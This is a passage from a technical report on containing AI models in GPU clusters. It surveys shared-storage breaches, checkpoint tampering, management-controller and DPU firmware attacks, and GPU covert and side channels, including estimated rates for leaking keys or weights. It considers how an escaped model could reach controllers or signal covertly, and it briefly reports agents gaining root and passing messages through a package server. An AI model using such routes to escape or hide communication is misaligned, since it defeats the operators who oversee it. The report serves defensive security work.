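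The researchers didn't need to exploit a flaw to run their own code, because a training service is meant to run its users' code. A proxy beside the job blocked nearly all of the job's traffic to SAP's internal network. SAP's admission policy rejected dangerous settings such as running as root, but let the job run as the proxy's own user, whose traffic was exempt from the block. Once past the proxy, the researchers found services that trusted anyone on the internal network.

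| What they reached | Why it was open | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Six shared file systems | No credentials required | Customers' code and training data, which they could read or change |
| A logging service | Cloud keys readable in its settings | Logs from SAP's services and customers' jobs |
| A server that installs software on the cluster | No authentication | Keys to SAP's container images and packages, then administrator control |
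| Kubernetes Secrets | Administrator control | Customers' credentials for other cloud services |

The researchers could open the file systems without being administrators. Each customer had a folder labeled with its ID, but the labels only organized the files. Only the proxy kept one customer's job out of another's folder.

The keys to SAP's container images gave write access as well as read access. An intruder could have altered an image and waited for other jobs to start from it, which is the same risk that an altered checkpoint poses.

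Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first one and replaced the exposed keys on February 16. On February 28, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by May 15, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing such flaws, but it says that SAP acknowledged them on SAP's website.

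Wiz argues that getting past the proxy would have been only "a minor security incident" if the internal services had been better protected. That seems right for the file systems. With a separate credential for each customer, the researchers could not have opened other customers' folders even after getting past the proxy, at least until they took over the cluster.

### The ByteDance sabotage, 2024

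The other older case involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with model training in a research project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. In a notice that November, the company said the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of frustration over how resources were allocated, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*.

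Social media posts claimed that the sabotage had hit a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) still put the damage at $10 million. Although ByteDance had a reason to play down the losses in public, it also had a reason to claim as much as it could in court, where it asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). That figure is probably a better guide to the scale of the damage than the rumors.

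The intern repeatedly denied involvement in 2024, according to TechNode (2024). By October 2026 the intern had admitted shutting down a colleague's program. ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says a court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all wages. ByteDance's appeal is pending.

None of this establishes that shared storage was the route. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes an account from former colleagues who say it was. They say one project kept prepared text data in a shared cache, and the intern altered it in a way that passed automatic checks but made it useless for training. The project's lead spent weeks looking for a fault, at first suspecting the file system. Training recovered only after the lead stopped using the shared disk, downloaded the original model files again and locked their permissions.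 The colleagues also say that files on the shared disk later carried hidden commands between nodes.

Huxiu presents these as one side's claims, to which the intern had not responded in detail. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the three colleagues who gave their names and found that two were joint first authors of one of the affected projects. Those two were well placed to know what went wrong, but that doesn't prove who did it. The parties also disagree about how long the episode lasted. The intern says about ten days, ByteDance says two months, and the colleagues say nearly five months.

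The anonymous report *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* also alleges that the intern altered trained models and used checkpoints to create login backdoors. Press reports of ByteDance's statements mention altered code but not checkpoints, so the allegation remains unconfirmed.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The facts of a Beijing criminal case are better established, because two courts have ruled on it. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an engineer whose department had moved to a new cluster in summer 2024. The company told staff they would no longer have access to the old cluster, but the engineer's login still worked there four weeks after the last notice. In September the engineer opened another department's folder and used full administrator rights to start a command to delete everything in it.

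The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff stopped it. It deleted 89 TB, including models the company had developed and their training data. Staff needed nearly 20 days to recover most of it. The engineer claimed to have believed the old cluster was abandoned. Prosecutors argued that the motive was to free up space for private work, and the court accepted their case. An appeal failed in June 2026, leaving in place a sentence of five years and ten months.

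The intent matters less for containment than it did to the court. The company had announced a boundary between departments but had not enforced it, so an AI agent using the same account could have done the same damage by misunderstanding an instruction.

In the 2026 tests of GPU cloud providers, Nanos and colleagues also found two kinds of storage fault that let them see information about other customers. Some storage servers did not properly enforce the rules about who could use which volume (a section of storage that works like a separate disk). In other cases, customers could get out of their own virtual network and onto the physical network that carried storage traffic. Nanos and colleagues give no worked example or count for either fault, and they class the result as exposed metadata, so this is not evidence that anyone could read another customer's checkpoints.

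One provider's exposed monitoring records also included the space used in each directory. A directory that grows by the same amount every few hours probably holds checkpoints, so an intruder could use such records to find the weights.

No breach made public in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used shared training storage as its main route from one job to another. Intruders in the second ShadowRay campaign did reach a shared drive, but they had got in through Ray. The lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and an operator that doesn't log reads might never notice.

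### Model files that run code

PyTorch checkpoints have traditionally used pickle, the format behind the message flaws in vLLM and similar software. Pickle's instructions for rebuilding objects can include function calls, so whoever alters a checkpoint can both spoil the model and run code on every node that loads it, with the loading job's permissions.

Safetensors, a common alternative, stores a list of names, sizes and positions followed by the numbers. The file contains no instructions for the loader to follow, so altering it can make the loader read the wrong numbers but can't make it run a program. PyTorch's own loader has accepted only approved types of object by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Developers can turn this restriction off, and in earlier versions of PyTorch the same restriction had a flaw that still let a file run code.

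A safe format protects only the files that use it. A checkpoint directory may also contain pickled settings, or Python code that defines the model. If a job loads its libraries from a shared drive, someone who can change those libraries can run code in the job without touching the checkpoint. Whatever the format, a model with subtly changed weights still loads normally.

### What signatures can guarantee

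A digital signature lets a job check that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a secret key signed it. If the cache had been signed before it was altered, the team that the ByteDance colleagues describe could have found the change in minutes.

A signature doesn't show that a checkpoint was good when it was signed. If a training job can sign its own checkpoints, an intruder who controls the job can sign bad ones. As with Hugging Face's token-signing key, moving the key to a separate service helps little if the service signs whatever it receives. An old checkpoint's signature also stays valid, so the job needs a trusted record of which checkpoint is newest.

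Speed is not a good reason to do without signatures. The cluster that Lablup studied saved a checkpoint about every two and a half hours, and its storage grew by roughly 1 TB per save. Suppose that 60 nodes share the work and that each can compute a file's fingerprint at 1 GB per second:

1,000 GB / 60 / 1 GB per second ≈ 17 seconds

Fingerprinting the saved files across the nodes takes about 0.2% of the time between saves, even if training stops while they do it. On a single machine, the same work would take almost 17 minutes. One service can then sign the short list of fingerprints. Restarting on a different number of nodes makes checking the files harder, because a node may need pieces of several files. Fingerprints of small blocks would let it check only the pieces it reads.

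### Read-only access and separate storage

Datasets, libraries and the original weights rarely change during a job, so an operator can make them read-only with almost no loss of speed. This prevents a job from changing what others will load, but doesn't stop it from copying the files. The storage server has to enforce the restriction. If only the node enforces it, an intruder with root access to the node can remove it.

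Checkpoints can't be read-only for the job that writes them. One compromise is to let a job add new checkpoints but not change or delete finished ones until a set time has passed. This conflicts with the usual practice of deleting old checkpoints to save space. At the rate in Lablup's study, about 9 TB a day, keeping everything for a week would take 65 TB, which is affordable for a large cluster. The rule would protect against a deletion like the one in Beijing if the person deleting files could not also change the rule.

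The strongest protection is to give each job its own storage and credential, with a server that refuses all other requests. A compromised job can then damage only its own files. But each training stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, so the operator has to allow some transfers. A separate service could check a finished checkpoint and copy it into read-only storage for the next job.

Fast checkpointing weakens this separation. To avoid waiting for the shared store, some systems save checkpoints to a node's own disk or another node's memory first and copy them to the store later. Complete or partial weights may then remain on a node when the next job starts there. The operator has to erase them, or encrypt them with a key that it destroys when the job ends.

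Automatic restart also needs an exception to storage restrictions, because when a node fails at night, the scheduler has to give the replacement access to the job's storage without human approval. Either the scheduler or a service it controls must therefore be able to open every job's storage, and an intruder who controls that component can do the same.

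## Management controllers and the computers inside network cards

Every node also contains computers that neither the scheduler nor the node's operating system fully controls. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC). Many GPU servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, which operators often use to isolate customers from one another. Both store their software on their own chips, so an intruder who alters that software can stay in a server after the operator has wiped its disks.

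### What a management controller can do

A BMC gives an administrator much the same control over a server as standing in front of it. According to Moore's conference talk *Lights Out* (2026), a single login gives access to the keyboard, screen and mouse, the power switch, firmware updates, and a virtual USB drive. To reinstall a server, an administrator attaches an installation image as a virtual drive, sets the server to start from it, and switches the power off and on.

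The controller has to work when the server's operating system is broken or missing, so it runs independently of that system, with its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the main processor runs anything. Security software on the server doesn't run on the controller and may not detect what the controller does.

Some controllers can also read the server's main memory directly. According to Moore, researchers used an HPE controller in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder with the same access could look for passwords, or for model weights moving from storage to the GPUs.

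Software with root access to a server can often send commands to the server's controller over an internal connection that has no login. Moore found that OpenBMC, an open-source controller program, gives these commands administrator rights. On a physical server, an agent with root access of the kind OpenAI's agents gained in July 2026 could therefore reach the controller, and from there the network that connects the controllers.

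### Why one network reaches every controller

If a technician needed ten minutes at each of Beam's 1,536 pretraining nodes to reinstall it, the work would take

1,536 × 10 / 60 = 256 hours

With all the controllers on one management network, a script can do the job without anyone visiting a server.

That network is just as useful to an intruder. Eclypsium warns in *A Historic First* that an attacker who takes over one controller may be able to spread to the others and make thousands of servers restart endlessly. Eclypsium sells firmware security, but its warning follows from what controllers are built to do.

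The management network may also be less separate than the operator thinks. Some controllers have their own network port, while others share the server's. Moore points out that a controller on a shared port sits behind firewall rules written for the server. On some machines, a command can switch the controller from one port to the other.

In the 2026 tests of GPU cloud providers, Nanos and colleagues found controller networks that providers had left open to customers. They report seeing information about other customers through these networks, but not taking control of those customers' servers.

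### Cloudborne, 2019

A rented bare-metal server has usually had earlier customers. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) notes that the same machine could pass through dozens of customers, each with direct control of the hardware. The company tested IBM's SoftLayer service to see what one customer could leave behind for the next, and named the weakness Cloudborne.

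The researchers picked a data center with few servers of one type, rented one and recorded its serial number. They changed a single bit in a comment in the controller's firmware, which had no effect on how it worked, and added an administrator account. Then they gave the server back and rented others until they got the same machine again.

IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. Eclypsium also found that the controller had kept its logs and root password, so a former customer who had learned the password could have tried to use it against the server's next user.

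The controller accepted firmware with one changed bit, which a signature check would have rejected. The researchers did not install working malware, but a customer could probably have installed something harmful. The controller already had the newest firmware available from Supermicro, the server's maker, so ordinary patching would not have prevented this.

IBM published a notice about the flaw in its cloud servers' management controller firmware 172 days after Eclypsium's first report. IBM rated the flaw as low severity, and the copy of its notice in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) cites the controller's limited processing power and memory. Eclypsium rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating is better justified, because a controller needs little computing power to read a server's memory or send data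 out. SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server’s BMC component* reports that IBM issued a firmware update.

### The MegaRAC flaw, 2025

Many server makers use the same controller software, AMI's MegaRAC, so one flaw can affect servers from many companies. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices, including some made by Dell, Lenovo and NVIDIA.

In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* described such a flaw, CVE-2024-54085. As with Ray, the software trusted a request because of where it seemed to come from. The controller let its own server connect without a password, so an outsider who made a request look as if it came from that server could get full administrator access.

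| Maker | Affected products |
|---|---|
| HPE | Cray XD670, a GPU server for AI work |
| Asus | RS720A-E11-RS24U server |
| ASRock Rack | One device, which Eclypsium judged from its code alone |
| Lenovo | Some servers |
| Gigabyte | Servers and motherboards with either of two common controller chips |
| NetApp | Nine storage and server models |

AMI sent its fix to the server makers, and each had to build and release its own update. HPE published its notice on April 9, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HPE security advisory (AV25-205)* (2025). Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) followed on April 25. An operator with servers from several makers had to wait for each maker's update while the flaw was already public.

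Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published. On June 25, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, citing "evidence of active exploitation". It was the first controller flaw on the list, and NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives July 16 as the deadline for US federal agencies to deal with it.

CISA did not name the attackers or victims, or describe what the attackers did. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown. Eclypsium found about 1,000 controllers exposed to the internet that might have been vulnerable, but that is not a count of attacks. Someone has used the flaw, but nobody has publicly connected that use to a GPU cluster.

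### Controller flaws in 2026

Moore's talk in August 2026 covered 123 confirmed flaws in controllers and similar devices from 31 makers. Nine were critical and 14 high-risk. Most require a valid login to exploit, but Moore found four ways, across three makers' software, to become administrator without one. The platforms in the study included NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a DPU common in GPU clusters, and Moore says NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies use OpenBMC. runZero, the security company Moore heads, was still withholding technical details at the time because it had not finished reporting the flaws to the makers.

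The study also measured how many devices an intruder could exploit without a login:

| | Known flaws only | Including the new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | 2% | 23% |
| Companies' internal networks | 8% | 29% |

About a fifth of the devices in the internet figures are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Excluding them raises the 23% to about 29%, the same as on internal networks. Companies' internal networks were no safer by this measure, and they were worse for known flaws. This matters for containment because a model's code starts inside the network. The internal sample came from companies in general, not AI clusters, and runZero sells software for finding such devices.

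Moore's team used 38 billion language-model tokens in one month on this research, including finding and testing flaws. A capable model that escaped its sandbox might be able to do some of the same work on the controllers it could reach.

Earlier research also found flaws in equipment for AI data centers. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 controller flaws and built nine working exploits. In Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, the security company Binarly says that two flaws it found in Supermicro's controllers could let malware persist in many servers, including some in AI data centers.

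There is less evidence of actual attacks in 2026. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reports more than 36,000 exposed controllers with an old password weakness. *24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026), a security vendor's article from the same week, gives a lower number but adds that researchers found ransom notes on some controllers. There appear to be no public reports of an attack on a GPU cluster through its controllers.

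### Network cards that keep tenants apart

A tenant with root access to a rented server can switch off any firewall in the server's operating system. The provider therefore needs to enforce its network rules somewhere else. A DPU lets it do so on the network card, where a separate processor runs the firewall and the rules that separate tenants. According to Nanos and colleagues, NVIDIA's reference design practically requires a DPU, the BlueField-3.

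BlueField cards run by default in "host-trusted" mode, in which anyone with root access to the server can reach the card's processor over an internal connection and install a new operating system on it. This is convenient for a company that runs its own servers, but in a bare-metal cloud it gives the tenant control of the card that is supposed to confine them.

NVIDIA also offers a zero-trust mode, which treats the server as a possible attacker. It turns off the internal connection, limits the server's ability to change the card's firmware, and stops the server from taking ownership of the network ports. The DPU looks like an ordinary network card to the tenant.

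Nanos and colleagues looked for the internal connection at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server. They do not report using it to take over the card. This shows that the mistake happens in practice, but not how common it is.

The same setting matters in a cluster with only one tenant. A developer might use DPUs to isolate sandbox nodes from the nodes that hold the weights. In host-trusted mode, a model that escaped its sandbox and got root access to the node could rewrite the card's rules and remove that isolation. In zero-trust mode, the model would also need a flaw in the card or a way to reach its management port.

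### Why reinstalling is not enough

Reinstalling the server's operating system rewrites the disk but doesn't change the controller's firmware, the firmware that starts the server, or the DPU's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can remain even after the disk is replaced.

A firmware update can also fail to remove an intruder if the compromised controller carries out the update itself. In 2021, researchers found malware called iLOBleed in HPE controllers. Moore describes how it faked updates and stayed in place. It could also erase the server's disks on command.

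After an intruder has had root access to a physical node, the operator has to check or rewrite every chip the intruder could have changed. If it can't do that reliably, replacing the hardware is safer than reinstalling the software.

### What operators can guarantee, and at what cost

Together, the available protections can limit who can send commands to a controller and provide good evidence that a node started with approved firmware, but none can guarantee that the controller has no flaws.

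**A separate management network** keeps tenants and sandboxes from reaching the controllers directly. Each node needs its own management port and cable, so Beam's 1,536 nodes would need 32 switches with 48 ports each, which cost little compared with the GPUs. The operator should also block connections between controllers, which normally need to reach only the management servers.

These network rules do not cover the internal connection between a server and its controller. Moore says bare-metal providers disable it, and OpenBMC has an optional filter that limits which commands get through. Without the connection, software on the server cannot read the controller's sensors, so the operator has to collect that data over the management network. Someone who takes over a management server can still command every node.

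With **signed firmware**, the controller installs only software its maker has approved, provided the check works. Some of the checks Moore examined could detect accidental damage but not tampering. Signatures on old firmware stay valid, as they do on old checkpoints, so the controller also has to refuse versions with known flaws.

Checking a signature takes almost no time, but installing fixes takes servers out of use. If an update takes 30 minutes per node, 1,536 nodes lose

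1,536 × 0.5 = 768 node-hours

Updating all the nodes at once would occupy the whole cluster for half an hour. Updating them one at a time would take 32 days, and a training job that needed every node would have to wait. But a faulty update installed on every node at once could disable the whole cluster, so it makes sense to try it on a few nodes first.

**Attestation at startup** gives the operator a signed report of the firmware on a node before the node receives any secrets. The report has to come from a trusted chip that the controller can't alter, because malware on the controller can make it report a false firmware version, as iLOBleed did. GPUs can produce similar reports about themselves. Attestation identifies the firmware that started, but it doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws or that nobody has broken into it since.

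The main burden is keeping a list of approved firmware for every type of part. If the operator forgets to update the list after a legitimate upgrade, healthy nodes fail the check. Even if only 0.1% of nodes failed by mistake, a job on 1,536 nodes would need one or two spares on average each time it started.

**Reflashing between tenants** replaces the firmware with a clean copy, even if no one has noticed a change. Nanos and colleagues recommend this for DPUs too. The operator has to write the copy by a route that the old firmware can't interfere with.

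In the Cloudborne test, IBM took about 45 minutes to prepare a server. If reflashing adds 15 minutes, a server reassigned every day loses about 1% of its time, and one reassigned monthly loses about 0.03%. Failed writes would add to the lost time, because a technician may have to repair the server by hand.

A developer that never rents out servers still has handovers within its own cluster. When a node that has run model-written code joins a training job, it may bring altered firmware to the machines that hold the weights. The developer can reflash the node's firmware first, or keep separate groups of nodes for the two kinds of work. Separate groups avoid the delay of reflashing, but nodes in one group may sit idle while the other is short of machines.

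## What experiments show about leakage between GPUs

Programs on the same machine share physical parts, such as links and caches, even when the firmware is clean and the network rules are correct. When one program uses a shared part heavily, another has to wait longer for it. By measuring that delay, the second program can tell that the first is active.

In a side channel, a spy program uses such delays to learn about a victim program. In a covert channel, a program sends a message to a cooperating program by deliberately slowing it down. A firewall can't block either kind, because nothing has to cross the network.

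### Three studies of linked GPUs

Three studies tested GPUs that NVLink joins inside one server. They have four authors in common, so they don't confirm each other independently.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program on one GPU can detect a victim program's activity on another. The tests used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs. The spy had an ordinary user account, and its GPU was directly connected to the victim's by NVLink. This link lets a program use the other GPU's memory, and the data passes through that GPU's cache, where the victim's activity is detectable. Two cooperating programs used this cache to exchange 3.95 MB per second with 1.3% errors. In a side-channel test, a classifier told six sample programs apart with 99.91% accuracy. Cache activity also rose with the size of a small neural network, so a spy could estimate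 how many artificial neurons it had.

The figure of 3.95 megabytes per second may be eight times too high. The programs used four parts of the cache in parallel, so if a P100 runs at about 1.4 billion cycles per second, each part would have had to carry one bit about every 180 cycles. But Dutta and colleagues measured 630 cycles for reading a 0 and 950 for reading a 1. A rate of 3.95 megabits per second would fit these times much better. This is only a suspicion, because the paper uses megabytes throughout.

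*Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) measured delays on the NVLink connection itself, between two V100 GPUs. The spy again needed no special privileges. The preprint reports a rate of 45.5 kbit/s with 3.22% errors, while the public record of the published version gives 33 kbit/s. Either rate is far below that of the cache channel.

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tested a DGX-1 and a Google cloud machine with eight V100s in *NVBleed*. Their best covert channel carried 70.59 kbit/s with a 4.78% error rate. They also tried to identify which of 18 programs a victim was running. Eight of the programs were molecular simulations and ten were fairly small neural networks.

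They scored this test with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's "AlexNet" answers, for example, that are right. Recall is the share of actual AlexNet runs that it recognizes. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 90% precision and 60% recall, F1 is 72%. A classifier can't get a high score by doing well on only one of the two.

The best F1 score in the 18-program test was 97.78%, which corresponds to about 176 correct answers out of 180, compared with about 10 from guessing. To get that score, the spy used both timing and NVLink's performance counters, which record how much data crosses each link. With timing alone, the best score was 96.77%.

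Both scores come from victims that used two GPUs on Google's machine. The best timing-only score there fell to 89% with four GPUs and 73% with eight. On the DGX-1 it rose from 83% to 88%, then fell to 82%, so more GPUs don't always make a victim harder to identify. The classifier could only choose among programs that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it could not have identified any others.

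*NVBleed* also reports leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud. A spy in one virtual machine identified which of 50 animated characters a victim in another was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.57%, compared with about 2% for guessing. However, the researchers rented one machine with four GPUs and created both virtual machines inside it. An unused NVLink connection still joined the spy's GPUs to the victim's, and its counters reflected the victim's traffic. This is good evidence that a virtual machine does not stop the leakage if the GPUs stay linked, but it doesn't show that Google puts different customers on linked GPUs.

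### Leakage past GPU partitioning

Dutta and colleagues suggested partitioning as a defense. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one data-center GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own processor cores, cache and memory. Two later studies found leakage between the parts.

*Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, showed that the partitions of an A100 GPU still share the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the server. Programs in different partitions could use the bus to exchange up to 6.8 kbit/s, with an error rate of about 3%. A spy program could also identify which of 12 language models a victim was running with 93.75% accuracy. These were small, old models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the victim kept moving their weights across the bus during use. A model whose weights stay in the GPU's memory would produce much less of this traffic.

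*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied the GH200, which combines a CPU with an NVIDIA Hopper GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory, and a driver moves busy regions to the GPU. All partitions of the GPU share the counters and the driver, which let programs in different partitions exchange data at about 8.5 kbit/s with a 1.5% error rate.

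A spy on the GH200 could also identify which of 20 language models a victim was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing, when the researchers trained their classifier at one cloud provider and tested it at another. The cross-provider test is more realistic because an attacker may not be able to record training examples on the victim's own machine.

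NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leakage was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. But the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. The side channel's leakage was coarse, revealing which model was running and roughly how much text it processed, but a covert channel can carry anything the sending program can read, including a password.

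### Newer GPUs and networks

Links between GPUs have become much faster since the P100 and V100 came out in 2016 and 2017. The P100's links carried 160 GB per second, compared with 1.8 TB per second for each GPU that trained Beam. Nazaraliyev and colleagues, who all also worked on *NVBleed*, now say the NVLink method relies on filling the link, which is increasingly hard to do. This may understate the risk, because *NVBleed* reports delays of more than 10% from transfers of only four bytes. But *NVBleed* did not test the switches that join GPUs in current racks, so its rates may not apply there.

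Leakage within a single GPU has become faster on newer hardware. According to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026), two programs sharing a GPU could exchange data at 20 Mbit/s on a V100, 27 on an A100 and 44 on an H100, with an error rate below 1%. One reason is that newer GPUs have more processor cores, each of which can carry part of the message.

The most recent study of separate GPUs, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026), did not use NVLink. It tested workstation-class cards from NVIDIA's Ada and Blackwell generations, not the GPUs used in large training clusters. A spy program on one GPU timed its own use of the server's main memory to detect when a program on another GPU was writing to it. The two programs could be in separate containers or belong to different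 users. A covert channel worked reliably at only 20 to 50 bits per second.

The side channel could reveal how long a language model's replies were. When the spy could tell where each reply began and ended, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means a perfect ordering. It managed this in six of nine tests on the three larger models. When the model determined when its replies ended, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The spy could sometimes also detect refusals, because some models' refusals are short. This worked well on one very small model but not at all on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

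The attack worked only if the victim wrote steadily to main memory. Song and colleagues also tested a more typical setup, vLLM with software that stores users' intermediate results in main memory. They tried to make it leak under four kinds of load, but the spy did no better than chance. Even when a victim did leak, the spy could not tell replies apart if they came a second or less apart. A busy public service would therefore be a poor target for this attack.

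The evidence on networks between servers is thinner. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how one tenant can slow down others by overloading a network card that gives direct access to other machines' memory. *Building A CSFQ-Inspired Transport for Switched CXL Memory Pooling* (2026) reports similar interference when several servers draw on one pool of memory. A timing channel needs such interference, but both studies are about performance and did not test for leakage. Such a channel could matter more than the others because it would connect different nodes. According to *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), the common Ethernet version of remote direct memory access also has no built-in encryption, so an intruder who can intercept the traffic can read it without measuring delays.

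### What the rates mean

The 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model amount to 16 trillion bits. At the rate *NVBleed* reports, sending them would take

16,000,000,000,000 / 70,590 ≈ 227 million seconds ≈ 7 years

A 256-bit encryption key would take

256 / 70,590 ≈ 0.004 seconds

| Where the two programs ran | Rate | 256-bit key | 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same H100 | 44 Mbit/s | 6 microseconds | 4 days |
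| Two P100s, through the cache (Dutta and colleagues) | 3.95 MB/s | 8 microseconds | 6 days |
| Two V100s, over NVLink (*NVBleed*) | 70.59 kbit/s | 4 milliseconds | 7 years |
| Two partitions of a GH200 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 8.5 kbit/s | 30 milliseconds | 60 years |
| Two partitions of an A100 (Miao and colleagues) | 6.8 kbit/s | 38 milliseconds | 75 years |
| Two GPUs without NVLink (Song and colleagues) | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |

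If the rate for the P100s is really in megabits, the weights would take 47 days instead of six. Errors would slow all of these channels further. At an error rate of 4.78%, about 12 of the key's 256 bits would arrive wrong, so the sender would have to repeat them. But even sending the whole key 100 times would take less than half a second.

Channels far too slow to leak weights can therefore still leak keys and passwords, and they can also carry notes. A 3,000-character page would take about a third of a second at *NVBleed*'s rate and 20 minutes at 20 bits per second.

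### When such a channel would matter

All of these channels connect only programs on the same machine, so a program that received the weights through one would still need another way to get them to the internet. The sending program would also need access to the weights. The attacks in the side-channel studies revealed which program was running, or how large a network or a reply was, but did not recover any trained weights.

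A program that can read the weights can usually send them faster by other means than through leakage between GPUs. Each of the GPUs that trained Beam had a 400-gigabit network connection, which is over five million times as fast as the channel in *NVBleed*. An intruder would need a covert channel only if the operator had blocked every ordinary route. OpenAI's agents passed messages through a shared package server, and operators should close routes like that one before they address hardware leakage.

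The laboratory conditions also favored the attacker. Dutta and colleagues say they developed their attacks "in a quiet environment". Other programs on the same GPUs would add noise. An attacker in a public cloud would first have to get onto the victim's machine, which is hard if the victim rents whole servers, as frontier developers mostly do.

Inside a developer's own cluster, the scheduler may put two runs on the same machine without any effort by an attacker. The fastest leakage channels are within a single GPU, so they could weaken the boundary between runs whose containers share a GPU, as some containers do at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's weights are safer because they are on separate servers.

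Denying sandboxes access to GPUs would not fully prevent leakage if the sandboxes still ran on the GPU servers. Song and colleagues found that an ordinary CPU program could also detect a GPU's writes to main memory.

### Defenses and their costs

Operators can restrict access to performance counters, and NVIDIA's drivers have offered this option since 2019. The restriction makes it harder for engineers to find out why a program is slow, and it gives only limited protection. In the test with 50 animated characters, reading the counters only once per second still gave an F1 score above 40%. Without the counters, the researchers could estimate the traffic from delays and scored over 83%. Cloud customers can also often install an older driver that lacks the restriction, so the provider would have to enforce it outside the customer's virtual machine.

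A coarser clock makes short delays harder to measure. But developers need precise clocks to test their software, and a spy may be able to make a substitute clock from other events on the machine.

Stricter partitioning addresses the cause. For MIG, this would mean also dividing the PCIe bus and giving each partition its own memory counters and its own share of the driver's time. The drawback is that one partition can't use what another leaves idle. If seven partitions each got a fixed seventh of the bus, a transfer that could otherwise use the whole bus would take seven times as long. Some of these changes would also need new hardware from NVIDIA.

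Operators could instead watch for suspicious traffic, such as constant tiny transfers between GPUs. Dutta and colleagues suggest combining ordinary transfers into larger ones so that an attack stands out more. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG gives each partition separate performance counters, so a detector inside one partition would probably miss a spy in another. The detector would have to run on the host and monitor every partition.

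Another approach is to hide the signal. When Song and colleagues had the victim keep a constant 256 MB of main memory in use, the spy's accuracy fell to chance, even after retraining. They did not measure how much this would slow a real service. Encrypting the links would hide the data but not the delays, and it reduces NVLink bandwidth on Blackwell GPUs by about 10 to 18%.

Placing programs on separate hardware is more reliable. In the tests by Song and colleagues, a victim delayed the spy by 336 nanoseconds when their memory traffic went through the same memory controller, and by 0.3 nanoseconds when it went through different ones. Their server had two processor sockets, each with its own memory, so an operator could separate two groups of programs this way, but not eight.

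Giving each job a whole machine removes all the channels in the table. A large training job fills its machines anyway, so this wastes no capacity. A job that needs five GPUs would leave three of a server's eight idle, or 38%, and a job that needs one would leave 88% idle. Most of the waste therefore comes from small jobs, such as evaluations and experiments. An operator can reduce it by letting jobs share a machine when they don't need to be isolated from each other.

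## What confidential computing can guarantee across many GPUs

Giving each job its own machine isolates it from other jobs, but the machine's operator can still read its memory. A developer that rents servers therefore has to trust the cloud company's staff and software with its model weights. Confidential computing reduces that need by using hardware to encrypt and isolate a workload so that the operator can't read it.

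Confidential computing helps with only part of the containment problem, because it is designed to protect a workload from its host, while containment has to protect everything else from the workload.

### How the weights reach a GPU

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the processor and GPU set up a protected area. NVIDIA separately describes the service that releases the key. Together, the steps are:

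1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, a service that decides which machines may have it.
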